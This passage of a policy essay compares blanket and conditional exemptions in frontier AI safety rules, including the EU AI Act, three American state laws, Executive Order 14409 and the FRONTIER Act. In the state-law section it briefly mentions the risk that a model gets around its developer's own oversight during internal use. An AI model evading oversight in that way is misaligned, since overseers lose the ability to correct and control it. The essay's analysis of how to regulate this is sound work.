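# Conditional and blanket exemptions, and how long AI safety rules last

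## What exemptions do to a rule

An exemption frees someone from a rule that would otherwise bind them. Nearly every rule has exemptions, because lawmakers cannot foresee every situation and a rule that fits most cases will fit a few badly. Exemptions also give people who dislike a rule a way around it. In *Making and bending international rules*, a study of escape clauses in treaties, Pelc describes the designer's problem as how to give governments the flexibility they need while preventing its abuse.

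Governments have begun to write safety rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These rules usually include exemptions for purposes such as national security or research. An exemption that looks harmless when a legislature passes it can leave the rule with little effect ten years later. Oversight therefore depends on durability, or how far a rule still binds the conduct its drafters had in mind after years of pressure. Some people think rules last best when their exemptions carry conditions. Others prefer blanket exemptions, and a few would allow none.

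### Blanket, conditional and in between

A blanket exemption puts an activity, actor or purpose outside the rule, so nobody has to justify individual cases. The EU's AI Act has one for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

A conditional exemption keeps the activity inside the rule and allows a departure only where the case meets stated tests. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a public authority may interfere with privacy only in accordance with the law, and only if that is necessary in a democratic society for one of a short list of aims, including national security. This paraphrase comes from guidance for lawmakers by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions (EDPS (2025)). Article 23 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation follows the same pattern as Article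 8.

Both designs can lead to the same result in a given case, as Bartels and Paddeu (2020) note in the introduction to their book on exceptions in international law. Killing a mosquito and killing a person in self-defence are both lawful, but only the second needs a justification. The practical difference lies mostly in the burden of proof, which determines who has to prove what and who loses if nothing can be proved. What an exemption is called can be enough to shift that burden. In *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule*, Viñuales (2016) distinguishes seven legal techniques, from scope clauses and carve-outs to derogations and excuses, and notes that the choice among them may also affect how much a tribunal defers to the party trying to escape the rule.

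Regulators have many options between fully excluding an activity and prohibiting it outright. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, describe those options for American regulatory agencies. A general permit lets everyone in a category go ahead unless the agency withdraws its approval. Under a specific permit system, or licensing, the activity is forbidden until the agency approves it. A loose general permit can closely resemble an exemption, but the agency can still tighten it, add conditions or demand information. Once a project meets the terms of an exemption, the agency has no power to do any of these things or to bring the project back under regulation.

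A waiver excuses a particular party from a requirement in advance. A derogation is a declared and usually temporary suspension of part of a legal duty, by a party that stays bound by the rest. A self-judging clause is a mixed form, an exception whose user decides whether its conditions are met. *Self-Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement* (Schill, 2011) defines it as a provision through which states keep a right to escape an obligation "based on unilateral considerations". *Self-judgment in international law* (Eichberger, 2024) discusses the standard example at length. It comes from the main treaty on trade in goods and lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The clause is worded as a conditional exemption, but the words "it considers" can give it nearly the effect of an exclusion, depending on how far courts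 will look behind the government's claim.

### Necessity and proportionality

Most conditional exemptions rest on two tests. The necessity test is whether the aim could be reached by a measure that departs less from the rule. The proportionality test is whether the gain from the departure justifies the harm it does to what the rule protects. Courts often use "proportionality" for the whole exercise, which they break into steps. The British judge Lord Reed gave a much-used version in a 2013 case about a Treasury order that cut an Iranian bank off from the financial system. Put simply, and following UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), his questions were these:

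1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Does the measure actually help to achieve it?
3. Would something less intrusive do, without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Do the likely benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

An ambulance crew may want to break the speed limit to get a patient with a stopped heart to hospital. That is plainly an important enough reason to consider speeding. Speeding helps on a clear road but not in a traffic jam. If the crew would arrive in time at the legal limit, they don't need to exceed it. Speeding past a school as the children come out might save twenty seconds, but that gain is too small to justify the danger.

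The actual British exemption is simpler. Section 87 of the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* lifts the speed limit for fire, ambulance and police vehicles only when keeping to it would be likely to hinder the job. This is a rough necessity test. It does not include the danger to other people, which British law handles through separate driving offences. The driver judges the need on the spot, without asking permission, and a court may review that judgment afterwards.

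These questions give an argument structure but don't determine its outcome. All the judges in the Iranian bank case accepted Lord Reed's list, but the majority struck down the Treasury's order and he dissented. If a necessity test is read too strictly, almost no measure can pass it. Lord Reed warned about the search for a milder measure, quoting an American judge who thought only a very unimaginative colleague would fail to come up with one in almost any case.

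### One rule, two drafts

Suppose a legislature requires developers to have an outside evaluation before internal deployment of a frontier model. Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. The legislature wants an exemption for national security, and its drafters offer two versions.

The exclusion reads: *This rule does not apply to a model that a developer builds or uses for national security purposes.*

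The 90-day order reads: *The minister may suspend this rule for one named model, for up to 90 days. The minister must explain in writing what harm to national security the evaluation would cause, why no smaller departure would avoid it, and why avoiding it is worth the risk of using the model unevaluated. The order takes effect only when the reviewer consents. Any further order needs fresh reasons and fresh consent.* The reviewer is a court, regulator or other body that is independent of the exemption's user and can refuse or end the exemption.

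Suppose an intelligence agency asks a developer to deploy a new model immediately to look for flaws in government networks, but the outside evaluation would take six weeks.

With the exclusion in force, the developer concludes that this is national security work and starts without filing anything or telling anyone. A month later, its engineers find the same model useful for writing commercial software. Whether the rule now applies again depends on how one reads "builds or uses", and no official is responsible for deciding. A regulator who hears a rumour has to establish that the rule covered the model at all, while the developer and the agency hold all the evidence. Some courts would make the developer show that it qualified for the exclusion, but only after somebody had brought a case.

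With the 90-day order, the agency has to persuade the minister, and the minister has to persuade the reviewer. Most of the argument will probably be about whether a smaller departure from the rule would be enough, such as using an evaluator with a security clearance, or running the model on this one task, cut off from everything else, while the evaluation goes ahead. If either would work, the reviewer refuses the order and the ordinary rule applies. Otherwise, the developer can start, and the duty returns automatically on day 91.

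| | Exclusion | 90-day order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove something | The regulator, if it suspects misuse | The minister |
| What they must prove | That the model's purpose was not national security | That evaluation would do harm, that no smaller departure would avoid it, and that the gain is worth the risk |
| To whom | A court, if the dispute gets that far | The reviewer |
| When | After deployment, if ever | Before deployment, and again for each new order |
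| If nobody acts | The exemption continues | The rule returns |
| Paper trail | None required | Written reasons for each order |

The argument about smaller departures has a real counterpart in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Finland* (2009). Finland had imported military equipment free of customs duty from 1998 to 2002. It relied on a treaty article that lets a member state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests, and argued that ordinary customs procedure could expose military secrets. The judges held that the treaty contains no general exception for public security measures, and that a state relying on this article must prove that it needs to. They found that Finland had not proved this, because customs officials were already under a duty of confidentiality and a state could still withhold all or part of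 a sensitive document case by case. That reasoning applies fairly directly to AI, with a security-cleared evaluator in place of the customs official, but the court's timing would not work. The judgment came seven years after the last of the imports, which is tolerable when the remedy is unpaid duty plus interest. A model can't be evaluated before its first use once that use has happened, so the 90-day draft requires the reviewer's consent at the start.

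Conditional exemptions vary widely in strictness. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), written for a California working group on frontier AI, lists five choices in designing an exemption process: whether the applicant must produce evidence, who decides, how long the exemption lasts, how mechanical the criteria are, and whether it takes effect automatically. The 90-day order is strict on nearly all of these. If a developer could instead certify itself permanently and was presumed to qualify, the exemption would differ from an exclusion only in requiring a form.

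### Four routes of erosion

Erosion here means that a rule remains formally in force but loses its effect, or that its members or makers abandon it. This can happen in four ways, and the two drafts differ in how vulnerable they are to each.

Legislators sometimes widen an exemption on purpose. The speed-limit exemption began with fire, ambulance and police vehicles. Parliament later added the vehicles of a national crime-fighting agency and, in 2015, other vehicles that respond to emergencies at an ambulance service's request. Each addition looks sensible, and the original condition still applies, so the new vehicles are exempt only when keeping to the limit would be likely to hinder their work. Under an exclusion, the limit would never have applied to them. An exemption can also grow without any amendment. Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing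 power, and Weil and colleagues warn that better algorithms can produce models that deserve coverage but fall below that threshold. In the invented case, developers would have a reason to label more of their work as national security work if such work needed no evaluation.

The test for an exemption can weaken while its wording stays the same. Reviewers can start to read "necessary" as "useful", or to accept the agency's word as sufficient reason. This is hard to spot from outside, partly because some deference is legitimate. Courts review more lightly in some contexts than in others, and a judge who knows little about cyber operations has grounds for caution. Self-judging clauses, which leave the decision to the state, are the extreme case. Eichberger finds that international courts have moved towards checking only whether the state acted in good faith when it relies on such a clause.

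Renewal can become routine. Biber and Ruhl observe that a permit is much easier to renew than to get, since the holder has already gathered most of the information and learned the procedure. That helps a small factory, but under the invented rule it could lead to a fifth order that repeats the fourth's reasons, when the model has already run unevaluated for almost a year. The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) recommends written explanations and a stated duration for every waiver, and advises an agency that has approved many similar waivers to consider revising the regulation itself. This makes sense when the regulation is out of date, but it could also make a run of temporary exemptions permanent.

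Finally, members can leave, or a legislature can repeal the rule. Unlike the other three routes, this one may become more likely when exemptions are stricter. States value self-judging clauses partly as what Eichberger calls a "safety valve", a way to depart from a commitment when political or economic pressure gets too high. A government that cannot get its 90-day order may get rid of the rule instead.

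Judging by design alone, the main risk to an exclusion is probably that it grows. The main risks to a conditional exemption are probably weak tests and rubber-stamped renewals, and the main risk to a rule with no exemptions is probably that parties leave it. These predictions need to be checked against evidence, and most of the long records come from outside AI.

### The test protects the default

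A necessity test preserves the default, meaning whatever happens when nobody proves anything, whether or not that is the safer outcome. In the 90-day draft the default is evaluation, so a model stays under oversight if evidence is missing, the application is poorly prepared or the reviewer is undecided. The choice of default matters more than usual with frontier AI, because evidence about the risks of a new model is often thin and many cases will depend on who had to produce it.

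In Montana, the test that stops a minister from waiving an evaluation too easily applies to government restrictions themselves. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), part of the state's Right to Compute Act, requires government actions that restrict the lawful private use of computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) counts tests and permits among those actions, and limits compelling interests to ones that the government cannot achieve through less restrictive means. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which welcomes the Act, accurately describes it as "a clear default of freedom". If a Montana agency adopted the hypothetical evaluation rule, the state would very likely have to defend the rule itself. The developer's lawyers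 would propose something milder, such as an in-house evaluation with a published summary. Lord Reed's warning suggests that they would never run out of such proposals, so the test would stop a regulator from requiring the evaluation.

EU law protects AI developers by limiting how much evaluation the regulator may demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that any evaluation the regulator requires must be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is necessary only if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. In the paper's worked example, on a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, the regulator might start with a cheap screening test and move to more expensive, more realistic ones if the signs of risk increase. But the duty to evaluate comes from the AI Act, and the regulator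 does not have to justify it afresh for each model.

A single statute can also use both defaults. Weil and colleagues suggest that open-source AI systems might be exempt in general, with restrictions allowed only if it is shown that such systems materially increase a specific risk, that lighter restrictions would not adequately limit that risk, and that the restriction is narrowly tailored. The minister faces much the same tests in the 90-day draft, but here the side that wants oversight has to meet them. If the evidence is inconclusive, the open-source system stays exempt, whereas the model in the 90-day draft would go to the evaluator.

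## The exemptions in today's frontier AI rules

Real laws contain provisions like both drafts of the invented evaluation rule, sometimes within one statute. The EU's AI Act has the widest range of them. The regulation has been in force across the EU since August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Some duties apply to AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and others apply to the general-purpose models that such tools run on. Several of the exemptions cover only systems or only models.

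### Military and security uses in the EU

Article 2(3) is a clear example of a blanket exemption. It excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, named only military purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. Nobody has to apply for it or report relying on it, and it has no end date.

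The word "exclusively" does narrow the exemption. The Act's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but do not bind them, cover mixed uses. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act. A system built for an army comes under the Act once the police start using it, even temporarily, and whoever uses it for the new purpose has to make it comply. The AI Act is therefore clearer than the one-line exclusion in the first section about the invented developer that found its national security model useful for commercial software. But the Act does not require anyone to record that a system is exempt or what it is for, so a regulator would probably hear about a change of use only from an insider.

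The exclusion matters less for frontier models than its breadth suggests. It refers to systems, and a model that a developer offers to the public as well as to a defence ministry is still on the market, so all the resulting duties apply. A court would probably treat a model built for a defence ministry and never sold to anyone else as outside the Act. The exclusion does not mention models, but the same article also preserves member states' powers over national security.

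### Research, testing and internal deployment

Two more exclusions protect research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both are blanket exemptions, though the second ends when the developer decides to release the system or model.

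This raises a problem with internal deployment. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and releases it in Europe in September. In between, the company's engineers use the model to find its own weaknesses, write code for the company's products and help design the next model.

Looking for the model's weaknesses is testing, which Article 2(8) clearly covers. Writing product code is ordinary business and fits neither exclusion well. Designing the model's successor is research, but Article 2(6) requires that research be the model's sole purpose, which is hard to argue for a model the company plans to sell. Article 2(8) covers research *regarding* the model, but it is debatable whether that includes research done *with* the model.

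However, the developer may not need either exclusion. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on a company that places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there commercially for the first time. Use by the company's own staff doesn't meet that definition. A recital adds that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that the duties could apply to some internal use, such as a hidden model that is essential to a public service, but it is unclear how essential the model must be.

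Two other provisions soften the effect. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for the most capable models. Once such a model is on the market, the developer must also assess and reduce serious risks from its development as well as its use. So the Commission may know about the model in the spring, and the developer may later have to account for what happened over the summer. On the narrower reading of the Act, though, nobody could require a risk assessment between March and September, which would be too late if the danger comes from internal use.

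### EU exemptions with conditions

The strictest conditional exemption in the AI Act has little to do with frontier models. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) has banned the police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, for instance by using cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The police may use it only where strictly necessary for one of three aims: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or locating a suspect in a serious crime.

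Articles 5(2) to 5(7) set out the procedure. A member state must first pass a law permitting such use, and without one the ban is complete. The police force then assesses the effect on fundamental rights and registers the system. For each use, it sends a reasoned request to a judge or an independent authority with binding powers. The judge or authority may approve the use only if objective evidence or clear indications show that it is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people it targets. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected. They also report each use to two regulators, and the Commission publishes yearly totals.

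This is close to the 90-day order. The main difference is that the Act sets no maximum number of days, so the time until renewal depends on the judge and on national law.

Article 46 is looser. Before a developer can sell a high-risk AI system, such as one for border control, the system must go through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. A national market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on sale) may let a particular system onto the market before this check is complete for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, health, or key infrastructure. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. In urgent cases, the police and civil protection services can start using a system without permission and request it during or after the use.

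The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so it waives the usual order of steps more than the standard. Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object, and if they do, the Commission decides whether the permission stands. Article 46 has had little use so far. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

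Article 53(2) exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. A model whose trained parameters are public is called an open-weight model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

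Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but they lose it if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A developer whose model exceeds it may argue that the model is an exception, but must substantiate the claim, and the Commission decides. Almost any model near the frontier in 2026 is past the threshold, so in practice Article 53(2) exempts smaller open models and hardly any frontier ones. A count of computing operations is enough to bring the duties back, without evidence that the particular model is dangerous. This test is easy to apply, but better algorithms weaken it, as Weil and colleagues warned.

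### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify it.

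Article 3 treats defence, national security and research differently. The treaty does not cover national defence. A state is "not required" to apply the treaty to its national security activities, on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. That is a condition of sorts, but the treaty assigns no court to check it. European members remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so the necessity test in its Article 8 can still apply to a security agency's use of AI where the newer treaty does not.

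The convention's research exemption is narrower than the AI Act's. It covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A dangerous experiment can therefore lose the exemption before the system is released. But each state mostly judges for itself whether testing poses such a risk. Each state also chooses whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Since private companies build most frontier models, this choice could matter more than any of the listed exclusions.

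### Three American states

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, but three states have passed their own. California was the first, with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking California's law. The New York law applies from 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, although many of its duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg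 Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They mainly require developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model, and notify the state of serious incidents. Because these are disclosure duties, an exemption mostly determines what outsiders get to know. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

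The broadest exemption is in the definition of catastrophic risk. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", and New York and Illinois copied the phrase. A developer that supplies an intelligence agency still has to publish its framework, but the framework need not consider harm from what the agency lawfully does with the model. There is no procedure for establishing that the activity is lawful. The US constitution restricts states' power to regulate federal operations, but the states could have asked developers to report that such uses exist.

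A definition can also narrow a duty without looking like an exemption. In California, the theft of a model's parameters is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois use the same wording, so a developer whose most dangerous model was stolen would not have to report the theft under that heading until someone was injured or killed as a result.

All three laws let a developer redact the documents it publishes if the redaction is necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full version for five years. This is a conditional exemption, but the developer applies it without needing approval, and it doesn't expire. It is not fully self-judging,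 because a redaction must actually be necessary, whatever the developer believes. In New York the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to publish a compliant document. But an official who has only the redacted version will struggle to tell which redactions to challenge.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* offers a partial remedy. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted versions of whatever they publish. At least one outsider will therefore see both versions, and the auditor must report on compliance with the section of the law that contains the redaction test. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, though it may not make payment depend on the result. The developer can also redact the copy of the auditor's report that goes to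 the state.

Only New York exempts research institutions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California has no such exemption. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they engage in academic research on AI models, so a university that sold a frontier model would be covered for that work. The next line exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, without that limit. The law would not apply to Empire AI even if it trained a frontier model for commercial partners.

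Commercial developers are still subject to oversight of internal deployment, and here the states go further than the EU. Each of the three state laws requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule". In California, the developer chooses that schedule and only has to inform the state. New York and Illinois also require the state to agree to it. Without that requirement, a developer could switch to yearly summaries by notifying the state, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that a yearly schedule was unreasonable.

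Finally, California and New York can each accept federal incident reporting in place of their own. A state office may designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers who declare that they will follow it count as compliant. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law. The designation has no renewal date, but the office must withdraw it once the federal rule no longer meets that standard. New York also requires copies of the federal reports.

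### A voluntary federal framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, takes the opposite approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, directs federal agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models".

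The order imposes no duty on developers, so it needs no exemptions. It states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. A developer that stays out does not have to explain why. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that developers that do join may learn little about how the government assessed their models, and that they have few ways to contest a designation. The firm also cites reports that earlier drafts of the order had a 90-day window.

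Open-weight models are the hardest case for such a framework, because a developer that has published a model's parameters can't take them back, so any useful review has to happen before release. The order doesn't distinguish open-weight models from others, so an exclusion for them would have to come from the framework that agencies wrote afterwards. That framework was still unpublished in mid-October 2026, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers among the unanswered questions. If the framework excludes open-weight models, that would be a blanket exemption with published parameters as the only test. Outsiders could not read the exemption's wording, whereas the EU's open-source exemption ends at a known threshold.

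Conner's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that developers may feel less free to refuse a review than the order implies. In the same month as the order, the government used export rules to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that has seen this happen may prefer a voluntary review to the risk of a forced suspension.

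### Emergency orders against a model

Two federal proposals let developers build and use their models by default and set the conditions under which the government may stop them. The structure is much like that of the 90-day order, but the government must meet the conditions to restrict a model rather than to excuse one from evaluation.

The first is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four others on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the same day, and that it had gone no further by early September. The bill would require safety frameworks and yearly audits, and would have licensed outside bodies continually assess the very largest developers.

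Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In the slowest case it would work like this:

1. On day 0 the Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination of risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
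2. By day 10 the developer may ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. An officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct it.
3. By day 40 the Secretary decides on that request.
4. On day 45 the provisional order lapses. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must by then have issued a final order, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons.
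5. The final order lapses 90 days after its issue. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and must lift any order once the risk has passed. Congress gets a copy of each order within three days. These terms directly address routine renewal, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals, and a Secretary could write much the same finding each time.

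The review is weaker than in the invented draft. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, which is a fairly deferential standard. Court review therefore starts after the restriction has begun, and the hearing before that takes place inside the department that issued the order. This is defensible for an emergency power, since getting a judge's consent first might take longer than the emergency allows. But the developer could be without a product for up to 45 days, with no independent review of whether the evidence was good enough.

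The bill has blanket exemptions too. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity, as the state laws do, and the emergency power depends on that definition, so the Secretary would apparently have no power under Section 8 to stop a danger that came from a federal agency's own lawful use of a model. Section 8 is also the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as export control, might still be able to restrict a model without using Section 8, as long as catastrophic risk was not a substantial part of the reason.

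Under the bill, the commerce official who would run the system could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. The official could therefore exempt more developers by regulation, but covering more would take an act of Congress. Letting the official lower the computing threshold would have been the obvious response to better algorithms. California handles this a little better, because from 2027 a state department must recommend updates in either direction to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

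If passed, the bill would also affect the three state laws. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the bill is aimed at.

The second proposal is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress when Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the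 draft weaker than the main bill in Congress.

Both proposals require the government to prove imminent catastrophic risk, but they differ in what happens while the evidence is incomplete. Under the FRONTIER Act, a preliminary determination is enough to stop a model for several weeks. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until a judge was persuaded, and evidence about a new model is likely to be most limited during those weeks.

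| Provision | Type | Who decides | Test | How long | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2(3): military, defence, security | Blanket | User | Exclusive purpose | No limit | Courts, if a case arises |
| EU 2(6): research models | Blanket | Developer | Research is the sole purpose | No limit | Regulator or courts, afterwards |
| EU 2(8): pre-market work | Blanket | Developer | Research, testing or development, not real-world tests | Until release | Regulator or courts, afterwards |
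| EU 5(1)(h): live biometric identification | Conditional | Judge or independent authority | Strictly necessary and proportionate | Set for each use | The same judge or authority, before use or within 24 hours |
| EU 46: early market entry | Conditional | Market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons, and requirements met | While assessment continues | Commission, if there are objections |
| EU 53(2): open-source models | Blanket, up to a threshold | Developer | Open licence and published parameters | Until systemic risk | Commission |
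| Convention, Article 3: defence and security | Blanket | State | None for defence; respect for international law for security | No limit | No court under the treaty |
| Three states: federal activity | Blanket | Developer | Activity is lawful | No limit | Attorney general, afterwards |
| Three states: redactions | Conditional | Developer | Necessary to protect listed interests | No limit | Attorney general; also an auditor in Illinois |
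| New York: academic research | Blanket | Institution | Academic research; none for Empire AI | No limit | Attorney general, afterwards |
| Order 14409: early access | No duty | Developer | None | Not applicable | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency order (pending) | Conditional restriction | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Federal court, final orders only |
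| Anthropic's draft: blocking a model | Conditional restriction | Court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Not reported | Court, beforehand |

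## The case for conditional exemptions

The AI Act's exclusion for military and security uses leaves no record, and supporters of conditional exemptions object to this more than to the special treatment of armies and intelligence agencies. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on laws that affect civil society, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the exclusion while the EU was negotiating the Act. They wanted governments to justify each departure from the rules as necessary and proportionate.

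Supporters of conditional exemptions focus mostly on what happens after an exemption becomes law. An official who must give reasons for using the exemption leaves a record that a regulator or judge can check and the person affected can dispute. If the exemption is badly designed, a court can strike it down and leave the rule in place. To end a blanket exemption, a court would have to extend the law to an area the legislature had left out, which judges are reluctant to do.

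European privacy law has tested this idea on a large scale. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them and sometimes have that data corrected or deleted. Article 23 allows the EU and its member states to pass laws that restrict these rights, but only under certain conditions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explains these conditions in its *Guidelines 10/2020 on restrictions under Article 23 GDPR* (2021).

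### Article 23, step by step

An exemption under Article 23 has to pass every one of these steps:

1. It may restrict only certain rights and duties. These include the rights to be informed, to see one's data and to object to its use, and the duty to warn people about data breaches. The right to complain to the regulator is not among them, so no exemption can take it away.
2. It must serve one of ten listed aims, such as national security, fighting crime, protecting the courts or protecting other people's rights. The list is closed, but one entry is "other important objectives of general public interest", which is broad enough for tax, public health and immigration control. The Board does not accept the cost of answering requests as a reason.
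3. A law must create it. An organisation can't simply point to an aim on the list. The law need not be an act of parliament, but people must be able to foresee when it will apply to them. It needs a time limit only if the reason for it is temporary.
4. It must respect the essence of the right, meaning that something of the right has to survive. A general exclusion of people's rights for a particular organisation or kind of data use fails this step, and its benefits then make no difference.
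5. It must be necessary and proportionate. The Board expects evidence of the problem, of how the restriction would help, and of why existing or less intrusive measures would not be enough. If the measure isn't necessary, nobody needs to ask whether it is proportionate.
6. Under Article 23(2), the law must contain specific provisions, where relevant, on eight matters: the purposes of the data use, the types of data, the extent of the restriction, safeguards against abuse, who may use the exemption, how long they may keep the data, the risks to people, and people's right to be told about the restriction.

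The government must also consult the privacy regulator before the law is adopted, and an organisation that later uses the exemption has to justify each use. In one of the Board's examples, a tax office is investigating someone who asks to see their file. The office may refuse while access would endanger the investigation. When the investigation closes, it must lift the restriction and tell the person why it refused and from what date they can see the file. The Board also recommends keeping a written record of each use, which the regulator can ask to see. The record should give the reasons for the use and the result of the necessity and proportionality test. This record is central to the supporters' argument, but the Board calls it good practice, so it is compulsory only if national law requires it.

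The fourth step comes close to banning blanket exemptions. But the GDPR itself has blanket exclusions. It does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as a state's national security work, or to police work against crime, which a separate directive covers. Article 23 therefore governs exemptions only where the GDPR applies.

### The UK immigration exemption

When Britain adopted the GDPR's rules in 2018, Parliament added an exemption that was new to British data protection law. It removed several rights, including the right to see one's data, to the extent that applying them "would be likely to prejudice" effective immigration control. A minister later gave the example of a person whose file would reveal that immigration officers were about to visit.

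The exemption was conditional because it applied only where prejudice was likely. But it did not specify how to decide whether prejudice was likely, and any organisation handling data for immigration purposes, including a private landlord, could use it. Two campaign groups challenged it in August 2018: Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights, and the3million, which represents EU citizens living in Britain.

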